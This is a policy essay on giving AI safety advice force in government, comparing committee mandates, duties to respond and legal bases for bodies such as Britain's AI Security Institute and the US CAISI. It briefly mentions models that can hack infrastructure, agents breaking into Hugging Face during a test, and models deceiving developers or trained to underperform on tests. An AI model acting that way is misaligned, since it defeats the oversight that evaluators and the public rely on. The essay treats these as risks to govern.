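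Britain's AI Security Institute has some freedom to publish. It published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model within days, but it says the sensitivity of its work prevents it from publishing the full scope of its methods and research aims. It began testing models in November 2023 and released its first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two years later. Much of this secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a water plant would help attackers. The government can keep those details secret and still let the institute publish its conclusion that the model is dangerous.

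The British institute most clearly lacks the fourth condition. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same Commons committee chair then asked the AI minister whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. The chair wanted a public reply by a set date, but the minister had no legal duty to give one.

The climate cases show that such a duty has limits. British ministers answered the committee every year and still turned down most of its recommendations, and Germany's stricter duty did not produce an adequate transport programme. Both duties made inaction visible, and Germany's also gave campaigners grounds to sue.

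A duty to answer AI safety warnings would also need much shorter deadlines. The water plant official has sixteen days, so a reply due in three and a half months would come too late for her. A government could require a named minister to answer an urgent warning within, say, five working days and always before the model's release. If the details were secret, the reply could go in confidence to a few senior MPs.

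### Whether publicity makes people less candid

Companies may tell advisers less if they expect the information to become public. A developer that voluntarily shares a model risks its reputation and perhaps its share price, and it can stop sharing. Ministries may similarly avoid putting doubts in writing or consult advisers only after making a decision.

A recent study of Anthropic gives the objection some support. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, received extensive access to the company and found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Anthropic removed so much data from the public version that some readers questioned the study's rigour, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works for OpenAI, a competitor. Anthropic might have refused such access if METR had insisted on publishing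 everything, but the redactions left outsiders unable to check the result.

The same episode also shows a way round the problem. A few days earlier, in documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic had disclosed that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose important risks. If a law required developers to give a safety institute similar information, the institute would depend less on their candour.

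It is also unclear how much access to models the British institute has lost so far by publishing its findings. It published its Mythos findings in April 2026 and still tested OpenAI's new model before release in September. Nobody has shown that Anthropic withheld its own model because it feared a bad report. The White House asked both companies to keep new models from the institute, which suggests that politics can threaten access at least as much as publication does.

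The Climate Change Committee's approach is a reasonable compromise for ministries. Officials can discuss unfinished plans with its staff in private, but the committee publishes its advice and the government must publish its answer. An AI adviser could also give a company time to correct factual errors and fix a flaw before publishing the details. The adviser would have to publish any recommendation to delay a release sooner, because it would be useless once the model was out.

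## Writing safety into the mandate

If a government wants ministers to respond to safety advice, it has to write that duty into a mandate, and small changes in wording can make a large difference. An official can satisfy "the committee shall consider safety" by adding a paragraph to a briefing paper, whereas "the committee shall not clear a model until it passes a test" can keep a product off the market.

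### Five forms of words

The table runs from the weakest form to the strongest.

| Form | Possible wording | What it obliges an official to do |
|---|---|---|
| One aim among several | "The committee promotes investment, adoption and safety." | Nothing definite in any single case |
| Duty to have regard | "The committee must have regard to safety." | Think about safety before deciding |
| Duty to consult | "The committee must consult the AI safety institute." | Show the institute the proposal and consider its reply |
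| Ranking | "Safety takes priority over growth." | Prefer the safer option where the two conflict |
| Bar | "The committee must not clear a model until it passes the test." | Refuse until the model passes |

In December 2025, Congress created a Pentagon committee on the future of AI and made safety one of several aims. The committee must both develop policies for adopting AI and analyse its risks, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A court would be unlikely to find that the committee broke the law by spending most of its time on adoption. Congress can still apply some pressure. The committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and members can question the committee if the report covers risk only briefly.

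A duty to have regard is slightly easier for courts to enforce. In a 2008 case about post office closures, the High Court in London held that officials with a similar duty, to have due regard to equality for disabled people, must consider the matter rigorously and with an open mind before deciding. A judge can cancel a decision if officials ignored the matter, but will not usually tell them how much weight to give it.

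The best-known American version is the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes every federal agency consider the environmental effects of its actions. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act forbids uninformed decisions but allows unwise ones. In an early abstract included in Turtle Talk's *Eric Biber (Boalt) on the Dysfunctions of Multiple-Goal Agencies* (2008), the law professor Eric Biber cites the Act's limited impact as a sign that agencies can resist outside attempts to change their culture. The Act has also been a burden, since opponents of a project can sue over whether an agency adequately considered its environmental effects.

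A duty to consult means that someone outside the lead ministry reads its proposals. English courts expect officials to consult while they can still change their minds, to give enough information and time for a proper answer, and to consider that answer conscientiously. A technology ministry that sent its safety institute a finished paper the night before a meeting might still consider the answer conscientiously, but it would fail to meet the other requirements.

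The White House order of June 2026 has three cabinet members design its testing framework "in consultation with" the Commerce Secretary and others. The budget director, who has the smaller task of finding grants for AI tools that detect software flaws, acts "in coordination with" two cyber officials. Coordination suggests closer work than consultation, but neither phrase lets the other officials block a decision. American drafters who want to give that power usually write "with the concurrence of". Executive orders also normally deny anyone the right to sue over them, so if the three cabinet members consulted nobody, only the President could effectively object.

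A mandate that ranks safety first still leaves officials to decide how much safety is enough. Congress told the National Park Service to conserve the parks and to let visitors enjoy them in ways that leave them unimpaired. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, reads this as putting conservation first, but points out that the Service still has to decide how much tourism is too much. Officials would face the same kind of question with the water plant model, which the company could release with monitoring, after two weeks, or after six, each option a little safer than the last. Taken literally, "safety first" would keep the model off the market forever, so officials would have to draw a line somewhere, and judges usually leave such questions of degree to them. Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* adds that ranking some goals above others can lead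 an agency to neglect the rest.

Only a prohibition stops officials from weighing safety against other goals. The Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies to take actions likely to wipe out a listed species, and private citizens can sue to enforce it. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it threatened the snail darter, a small fish. Congress exempted the dam the following year. A prohibition works until legislators object to its effects, and they then at least have to change the law in public. It also needs a test that gives a clear answer, and no such test exists yet for many dangers from AI.

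### Biber on agencies with several goals

Officials may neglect a safety goal even if the mandate states it clearly. Biber starts from Holmstrom and Milgrom's result that workers neglect tasks nobody can measure, and distinguishes goals that help each other from goals that conflict. Officials neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure, but they have no reason to neglect a goal that helps them reach the others.

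Safety can support growth or conflict with it. A hospital may buy an AI system only because somebody has tested it, but in the water plant case, acting on the test result means a six-week delay. By Biber's reasoning, a technology ministry would do plenty of the testing that reassures customers and little of the testing that delays a product. Its overall safety record might look good even though it failed in the cases where safety and growth conflicted.

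Biber argues that this happens even if the industry has not captured the agency and the agency's staff share the legislature's aims, because staff respond to rewards, which depend on what the legislature can see. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration has to review new drugs promptly and also ensure they are safe and effective. The length of a review is easy to measure, but the harm from a drug that should have been rejected may take years to appear.

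Agencies could try to measure the neglected goal better. Biber doubts that many will, because their missions, their history and the training of their staff all favour work they already do. Some things are also just hard to count, such as rare animals that hide. That leaves remedies from outside:

| Biber's remedy | An equivalent for AI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature takes the decision back | Parliament sets the conditions for release | Legislators have little time |
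| Split the agency | Move the safety institute out of the technology ministry | Often impractical, since the goals are linked |
| Order the agency to measure the neglected goal | The ministry must record near misses | Staff may resist |
| Let another agency comment | The institute advises on drafts | The ministry can ignore the advice |
| Let another agency block decisions | The institute must clear dangerous models | Lawsuits, or much of a leader's time |

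The last two differ in how much power the outside agency has. Biber expects an agency with more power to protect the neglected goal better but also to impose a greater burden. Who bears that burden depends on who enforces the decision. The President enforces White House review of regulations, which takes up his staff's time. Citizens enforce the Endangered Species Act by suing, which takes less of the government's attention but leads to long court cases.

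Biber's framework draws on economic theory and case studies, especially of the US Forest Service, so it cannot show how often each remedy works. For simplicity, it also treats Congress as the only body that instructs an agency. An inter-ministerial committee answers to several ministers who may want different things, and clearer wording in its mandate will not settle a disagreement between them about its purpose.

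### India's nine terms of reference

India's AI Governance and Economic Group has nine terms of reference, one of which covers risk. Under that term, the group is to "study" the emerging risks of AI, gaps in regulation and the need to amend laws. Under the preceding term, it is to "promote" responsible innovation and beneficial deployment in important sectors. The group can fulfil its duty to study risk by writing a report, but to fulfil its duty to promote AI it has to get systems into use.

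Most of the other terms concern coordination and jobs. The group coordinates policy across ministries and regulators, oversees national initiatives on AI governance and develops India's position on the subject. It took over the Economic Survey's ten-year plan and must assess in advance how AI will affect workers, allowing for informal work and regional differences. It can also issue guidelines to make sure companies comply with local laws. This is its nearest equivalent to a regulatory power, and it depends on what those laws already require.

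The remaining term is the sorting of AI uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", which also came from the Survey. MeitY kept the Survey's list of criteria (data, skills, law and jobs) and did not add the harm a system could do if it failed. Two invented cases show how much this could matter:

| | AI that reads hospital scans | AI that runs a water plant's pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Patchy patient records | Years of sensor readings |
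| Skills | Too few trained staff | Engineers used to automation |
| Law | Unclear who is liable for mistakes | Nothing forbids it |
| Jobs | Some specialists lose work | Hardly any change |
| Likely category | Pilot | Deploy |
| Worst likely failure | Missed tumours, some of which a second reader would catch | Unsafe water for a city |

The pump controller does better on every criterion, although its failure could hurt far more people at once. The group could work around this by treating a missing safety law as a gap in the legal framework, or by using its study of risks to propose a new criterion, but no term requires it to do either. Adding "and the severity of possible harm" to the list of criteria would fix the sorting with almost no effort.

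Even with that phrase, the term would miss the model in the water plant example, because the group sorts uses and nobody would submit breaking into a water plant as a use. A general-purpose model can do many things its developer never proposed, so a mandate also has to cover what a system can do. The memorandum also does not require any ministry to follow the group's categories, and it sets no deadline for the group to publish them.

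### The Super Intelligence Force's charter

President Trump announced the US Super Intelligence Force, whose main aim was to coordinate the government's efforts to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). He added that it would protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans (MeriTalk, *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*). Weeks earlier, he had promised not to hinder the industry's growth in any way and to look for wrongdoing through the existing criminal and civil courts.

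The charter has a different emphasis, requiring the Force to find ways for government and companies to prepare for threats to the country and its people. The White House released little detail about the task force, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, but Politico obtained a copy of the charter, and the Croatian news site N1 relayed Politico's account in *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*. The Force's remit covers finance, energy, transport, farming and emergency services, and the charter singles out biological threats and threats to the water supply. In August the administration had already started a programme to protect water plants after a series of cyber-attacks on local systems.

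The charter is more specific about threats than India's terms of reference, and the finding in the water plant example would clearly fall within it. Its treatment of regulation is more guarded. The Force's report on risk has to cover threats to civil liberties, cyber-security and standards for advanced models, and also the possible consequences of too much regulation. Politico's account mentions no similar request to cover the consequences of too little. An official writing the report could include those under the other headings, but would have to think of doing so.

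The charter makes AI companies ultimately responsible for the risks and opportunities their models create. The government is to understand the changes under way and enforce the law. This division of labour is defensible because companies know their models best and can fix them fastest. It works less well when existing law does not forbid what a company is about to do. For example, no federal law forbids a company from releasing a model on the grounds that the model can hack.

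The charter could lead to a firmer duty to report incidents. The Force has to review how companies report incidents to the government, and media reports cited by Hindustan Times add that it will examine whether the law should require them to. Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, said that officials would not "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He described the goal as continuing to win and doing so responsibly, which leaves open what the Force should do when the two conflict. When the Force was announced, Senator Mark Warner complained that nobody knew whether Clayton's new role would include setting safety standards or reviewing advanced models. The reported charter has the Force make recommendations on both incidents and standards, which is well short of the power to hold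 a model back.

The Justice Department's own task force, its main contact with the Force, has a mandate that leans further towards growth. In a memorandum of 13 October 2026, the department told it to recommend enforcement priorities that preserve public safety. It must also advise on laws and rules that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This wording partly prejudges the review of a model, because a lawyer on the task force who favours a compulsory delay for dangerous models would first have to argue that the delay is not burdensome.

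### Aviation after ValuJet

Legislators have removed promotion from an agency's mandate before, most clearly in American aviation. For decades the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to promote flying as well as keep it safe. On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Senior officials assured the public that the airline was safe, but it then emerged that FAA staff had suggested three months before the crash that the agency reconsider whether ValuJet was fit to fly.

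That October Congress made safety and security the highest priorities in air commerce and removed the word "promoting" from the FAA's aims, but it kept the agency's job of encouraging and developing civil aviation. Safety now ranked above that job, where the two aims had been equal before. In 2009 Biber still counted the FAA among agencies with conflicting goals, and quoted the US Code as of 2000, under which the agency's head "shall encourage the development of civil aeronautics".

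Later inquiries found problems that the ranking was supposed to prevent. In 2008 the Transportation Department's inspector general told Congress that an FAA office had become too collaborative with Southwest Airlines, which had flown 46 jets overdue for crack inspections. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, a House committee reported in 2020 that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, and that Boeing employees who did certification work for the agency had not always passed on safety concerns.

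The 1996 change may still have helped. Flying on American airlines became much safer over the following years, but for many reasons, and nobody can isolate the effect of one phrase. The new wording did not change the agency's daily work. The FAA relied on manufacturers' staff because it had too few engineers to check every part itself, and in 2018 Congress pressed it to rely on them more. A committee whose mandate puts safety first will have the same difficulty if all its technical staff belong to the technology ministry.

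### Growth returns to nuclear and other regulators

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep safety apart from promotion, but it has since made the growth of nuclear energy part of the commission's instructions again. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the commission to rewrite its mission statement to provide for regulation that is efficient and does not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The Act kept the existing safety standard, so the commission must still refuse a licence unless it has reasonable assurance that a plant will adequately protect the public.

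President Trump went further in May 2025, ordering the commission to consider safety, health and the environment alongside nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security. The order also calls for a final decision on a new reactor within 18 months. The argument for both changes is that caution can also lead to deaths, because a country that builds fewer reactors may burn more coal and gas, and air pollution from coal has killed far more people than nuclear accidents have.

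In the table's terms, the safety standard is a bar, while the economic aims are a statement of purpose and a duty to consider. The bar should take precedence on paper, but "reasonable" and "adequate" have no fixed meaning, so officials must use judgement, and the economic aims can affect how they interpret those words. The deadline may have more influence than either the standard or the aims. A reviewer with one month left and an unanswered question about a cooling system must either miss a date that everybody can check or accept a risk that nobody can measure. Biber expects safety to lose out in this situation.

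Britain has applied similar wording to many regulators at once. Under the Deregulation Act 2015, regulators covered by the growth duty must have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth and consider the importance of acting only when needed and in proportion. The duty took effect in 2017, and in 2024 ministers extended it to the regulators of energy, water and communications. Under the official guidance, growth does not automatically outrank a regulator's other duties or excuse companies that break the rules.

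A company could rarely use this duty to defeat a regulator in court, because the regulator only has to show that it considered growth. But the company can cite the duty in every meeting, and a regulator with a small budget may prefer to avoid the argument. The ministries that promote AI have no equivalent duty to consider its dangers. Adding one would be the easiest change for a government to make, though judging by the environmental act, its effect would be modest.

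Personnel decisions can signal a government's priorities more strongly than any of these phrases. In January 2025 British ministers pushed out the chair of the competition regulator because they wanted it to do more for growth. The removal alone made clear to other regulators what ministers expected of them.

### Model clauses

The following clauses are for a committee with both growth and safety aims, in a country that has an AI safety institute. All periods are in calendar days.

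1. **Purpose.** The committee helps the country benefit from AI and prevents serious harm from it.
2. **Ranking.** If a system could kill people or disable an essential service, the committee puts preventing that harm first. In all other cases it weighs the likely harm against the benefits, including the cost of delay.
3. **Trigger for review.** The committee keeps a public list of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a protected network without human help. When the institute finds one of these in a system, it tells every member within one day. The developer may not release the system until the committee clears it or the head of government decides. The committee has 21 days.
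4. **Safety seat.** The institute's director is a full member. The director can add an item to any agenda, call a meeting at three days' notice, and attach a two-page summary that no ministry may edit.
5. **Escalation right.** If any member objects to clearance on safety grounds, or the 21 days run out, the question goes to the head of government, who decides within 15 days. If there is no decision by then, the developer can ask a court to order one.
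6. **Duty to respond.** The minister responsible for the subject answers each of the institute's recommendations in writing within five days, and before any release. A minister who rejects one gives reasons.
7. **Publication.** The committee publishes the recommendation and the answer within 30 days, without details that would help an attacker. Each year it also publishes a list of every system the institute has tested. The institute can warn people at risk at any time.
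8. **Periodic evaluation.** The committee revises the list of capabilities every six months. Every two years the national auditor reports to parliament on how many systems the committee held, for how long, and which of its decisions turned out to be wrong.

The ranking covers only the worst harms because a general rule of "safety first" would either block everything or have no effect. Under the clauses, the institute has to find a capability, which testers can demonstrate, but does not have to prove that a disaster is likely. The yearly list of tested systems makes it easier to notice when bad results are left out of the papers.

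### The water plant case under these clauses

The official makes her finding sixteen days before the release. Breaking into a protected network is on the list, so on day 1 her institute tells every member and the hold begins. The interior minister reads two pages in plain language about water plants instead of a phrase about residual cyber risk. The institute also warns the operators, who can start disconnecting equipment that does not need to be online.

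The institute recommends a six-week delay. The technology minister has to reply in writing by day 6. Suppose he rejects the delay because the company has promised to monitor how customers use the model. His colleagues can then ask the institute whether monitoring would catch an attack in time. The committee holds its scheduled meeting on day 10. Most members side with the minister, but the institute's director objects, and the question goes to the head of government.

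The head of government has until day 25 to decide, nine days after the planned release. If she accepts the six-week delay, the model comes out on day 58. If she sides with the company, it comes out up to nine days late, the operators will have been warned, and she will be responsible for the decision. In either case, she has authority over both ministries and will have heard the finding in the institute's own words before the model is released.

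Clause 3 needs a law that lets the government hold back a private product. Without one, the rest of the procedure still runs, but the company can release the model on day 16 while the head of government is deciding. She could ask the company to wait, and it might well agree. Most of the other clauses bind only the government and need no new law.

### The costs

Some of the institute's mistakes would delay developers of safe systems. In the earlier example of 100 AI systems, the head of government rejected eight mistaken objections. If those appeals took as long as the one in the water plant case, eight sound systems would each reach customers nine days late. If the committee used all its 21 days before an appeal, each delay would be 21 days. The list of capabilities should keep most ordinary products out of the procedure. Giving the institute's objections the benefit of the doubt does the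 least harm where a few days matter little, but it would do more harm where a hospital is waiting for a system that reads scans.

A head of government might manage the 14 appeals in that example, but a long list or an anxious director could produce many more, and a busy leader would start passing them to an adviser. The adviser would then have the influence that the clauses took from the technology ministry.

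A full seat could change the institute as well. A director who votes on releases shares the blame when a cleared model does harm, and may become too cautious or start dropping one objection to win support for another. The American committee on foreign investment avoids this by giving its intelligence analyst no vote. A government that preferred this arrangement could let the director attend and speak but give the interior minister the right to object, though it would then depend on the minister to use that right.

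The list will always be incomplete. A model that deceives its developers might pass every test on it, and developers who know the list could train a model to do badly on those tests. Revising the list every six months helps, but new models can appear more often than that. The director could still bring an unlisted danger to the committee under clause 4, but without the protection of a hold.

Finally, a hold that applies only to models the institute has tested would punish companies for cooperating. If sharing a model could delay its release by several weeks, a company in a close race with a competitor would have good reason to stop sharing. A government that adopts clause 3 therefore also needs a legal right to test every advanced model before release, whether or not the company agrees.

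## Legal basis and survival of the body

A president or prime minister can order the government to follow most of the model clauses, and a successor can revoke that order. The survival of a committee or safety institute therefore depends partly on the kind of document that created it.

| Legal basis | Example | Who can change or close it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Britain's AI Cabinet Committee | The Prime Minister | The same day |
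| Ministerial memorandum | India's AI Governance and Economic Group | The ministry, with a new memorandum | Days |
| Executive order | The US testing programme of June 2026 | The President | The same day |
| Statute | Britain's Climate Change Committee | Parliament | Usually months, if the votes are there |

A head of government can undo an executive order as easily as an announcement, so the order mainly binds the officials below. The US Commerce Secretary, for example, can reorganise an office his own department set up but cannot cancel a programme the President ordered. A statute also binds the head of government, but only until parliament changes it. Germany's parliament did so when it removed the duty on ministries that missed their climate targets.

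### Two Australian climate bodies

Australia's experience comes close to an experiment on how a body's legal basis affects its survival. In 2011 Julia Gillard's Labor government announced a Climate Commission to explain climate science to the public. The same year, parliament passed an act creating the Climate Change Authority to advise on emissions targets and review climate policy. Tony Abbott's conservative coalition won the September 2013 election and wanted to abolish both.

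The government closed the Commission the day after taking office, and doing so took only a phone call from the environment minister to the chief commissioner, Tim Flannery. Closing the Authority required a bill, and the Senate, which the government did not control, refused to pass it. In late 2014 the government needed votes for its own climate policy from a small party led by the mining magnate Clive Palmer. Palmer wanted the Authority kept, and the government agreed.

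Flannery and his colleagues started again as the Climate Council, a charity funded by donations. It can publish whatever it likes, but no minister has to give it data or reply to it. The Authority kept its legal power to conduct and publish reviews. In February 2014, with the abolition bill still before parliament, it told the government that the 2020 target was far too weak, but the government kept the target.

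The government could still weaken the Authority without closing it. Its staff shrank to around ten, its chair resigned in 2015, and ministers appointed new members. When the Authority reported on climate policy in 2016, two longer-serving members published a dissent complaining that the majority had fitted its advice to what seemed politically possible.

The statute proved useful after Labor returned to power in 2022, because the new government had an institution to build on, if a small one. Parliament gave the Authority the job of advising on new targets and yearly progress, and required the minister to give reasons for rejecting its advice. But the act had protected the Authority only because the Senate would not repeal it. With a majority in both houses, Abbott could have closed the Authority within months. The two bodies also had different jobs, and a government may find it easier to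 drop a public information campaign than its official adviser on targets.

### A council that stopped meeting

A government can reduce a body's role without closing it. Manmohan Singh set up India's Prime Minister's Council on Climate Change in 2007, with ministers and outside experts as members, and it produced a national action plan the following year. Narendra Modi's government appointed a new council in 2014, which met in January 2015 and rarely afterwards.

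*The limits of opportunism* (Pillai and Dubash, 2021) describes the council as one of several Indian climate bodies that governments created opportunistically, often in response to international negotiations, and did not develop into lasting institutions. A council that depends on the Prime Minister's interest has little to keep it going when he turns to something else. No one decided to abolish this one, so the government had no such decision to defend.

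A law can require a minimum number of meetings, as Congress did for the Pentagon's committee on the future of AI. If the meetings stop, the breach is at least visible, but the requirement does not make ministers bring important matters to the meetings.

### The American institute under three names

President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Two days later the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, to be set up within the standards agency NIST, to help the department carry out its duties under the order. The Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) lists the institute's first tasks as developing standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing places where researchers could study new risks and deal with known harms. The institute would also align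 its work with similar institutes in allied countries.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The US AI Safety Institute survived because the order had not created it. The Commerce Department had set it up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has its own statute. The institute kept its staff and budget, but the revocation removed the duties it was meant to support and left it without a settled purpose.

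On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new purpose. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would still test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, but its list of tasks no longer included authenticating content or addressing known harms. Instead, it was to assess foreign AI systems and the state of international competition, and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. By March 2026, a presentation by NIST (2026) listed the spread of AI through the American economy first among the centre's five areas of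 focus.

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Presumably for that reason, the centre soon received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The six tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Unlike the first renaming, this one therefore left the centre's job largely unchanged.

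Congress has never passed a law establishing the centre. Its budget stayed at $10 million from fiscal 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a loan from a government technology fund brings the year's total to about $15 million, and that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the centre.

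Without a statute, the executive can also rearrange the centre's management as it likes. The Information reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that around April 2026 Lutnick invited the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to run the centre jointly with him. A White House official attributed the later plan to move three of the centre's senior people to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. That may be a good reason, but the executive was not required to give it to Congress beforehand.

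### Survival without influence

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, wrote in the summer of 2026 that the centre had been "sidelined", though it was not under threat. Its best evidence is the administration's decision to put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, and the centre had apparently tested a model days before that model went offline. But according to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the centre's tests seem to have had little effect on it.

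This goes beyond the water plant problem because the testers' own department made the decision. But no one in government or at the companies has to listen to the testers.

The same article reports that in May Commerce removed a section of its website about testing agreements with three companies, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their new models listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The centre could have found problems that the companies kept private, so this is weak evidence about the quality of its work, but better evidence that the public now gets little information from it.

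Some of the technical work continued. In February 2025, weeks after Trump revoked the order, the institute and Scale AI announced a research agreement, which lasted through both renamings. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the agreement produced its first result on 28 October 2026. The result was DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful ends. The government chose the subject, and Scale ran the test on about 30 advanced models. It found that the models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be misused.

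Closing the institute in January 2025 would probably have ended that project and scattered its staff. Because it stayed open, a later government that wanted serious testing would have people who know how to do it, much as Australia's Labor government had the Authority in 2022. But the institute's survival can also mislead the public, who may hear a minister truthfully say that the country has a testing centre and assume that somebody acts on its findings.

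### What a statute would change

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants to establish the centre in law. He argues that it is "unhealthy" for every administration to create a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Kratsios supports him but wants the centre to concentrate on technical standards. Obernolte and four colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on 18 June 2026, and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later.

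The bill would give the centre a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to vote separately each year to provide the money. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it.

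A statute would make the centre harder to close and might help it recruit, since good engineers are wary of joining an office that could close. Testing would stay voluntary, and nobody would have to follow the centre's findings. The bill only calls for a study of whether the centre should have more powers or leave NIST. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that the centre could then do roughly what it does now, but "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

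Another bill would make reviews compulsory but assign them to the National Security Agency instead of the centre. The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to submit powerful models to the agency before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations, but could release a model if the government missed its deadline. If both bills passed, the centre would have a secure legal basis, but the agency would conduct the reviews that could delay a release.

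Neither bill is close to becoming law. A Senate committee approved an earlier bill to establish the centre in 2024, but its sponsors had to start again in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will also lapse. The Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shape of their AI legislation is still unclear. Broad support has so far not been enough to get the centre a statute, which is a reason for caution in advising a government to wait for one.

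### Temporary bodies and review dates

There is also a case against permanence. If Congress had written the institute's tasks into law in 2023, it would probably have copied that year's concerns, with the authentication of AI-generated content near the top. According to the House Science Committee, the June 2026 committee amendments to Obernolte's bill added standards for AI agents and the study of AI systems that carry out AI research, which hardly anyone would have put in a 2023 statute. A permanent agency also acquires staff and routines suited to its first job, and Edge and Liang's findings on bank regulators suggest that routines can be hard to change.

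A temporary body is easier to assign to a new problem. It can borrow specialists who would not want a government career, and Kratsios has said he wants the centre to attract people for "tours of duty". If it turns out to be useless, it ends. Temporary status suits a body with one question to answer, such as the Super Intelligence Force with its 120-day deadline, but it suits model testing much less well, because new models keep arriving and a company that dislikes the testers can wait for their body to expire.

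Legislators sometimes compromise by putting an expiry date in the law. Obernolte's bill appears to do this. PolicyRisk, which publishes automated summaries of bills, reports that the section establishing the centre would end after five years. A useful law can expire, however, because legislators are busy or quarrelling about something else. A 2015 American law that helps companies and the government share information about cyber-attacks was due to expire in September 2025. Congress has since extended it only to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Thirty-five business associations want ten more years. The House put the extension into its annual defence bill, which then stalled in the Senate over the size of the budget and military action involving Iran.

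With a review date, unlike an expiry date, the body continues unless parliament decides to change or close it. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a testing body will still be useful in five years, and a 50 percent chance that parliament finds time to consider it and, if so, decides correctly. There is then a 40 percent chance of losing a useful body by neglect under an expiry date, compared with a 10 percent chance of keeping a useless one under a review date. Closing a useless body also takes less time than rehiring the staff of a useful one.

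Reviews of the body are easy to ignore, so the law would need to say who carries out the review, when it is due and what happens next. The national auditor could report after three years, and the minister could then have six months to propose keeping, changing or closing the body, with a vote in parliament on the proposal. The statute would set out only what should outlast any particular model: the existence of a testing body, its power to examine models and publish its conclusions, and a named minister's duty to answer them. The list of dangerous capabilities would stay outside the statute so officials could revise it without a vote in parliament.

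A government that disliked the body could use the review as an excuse to close it, but would still need a majority in parliament, which Abbott did not have.
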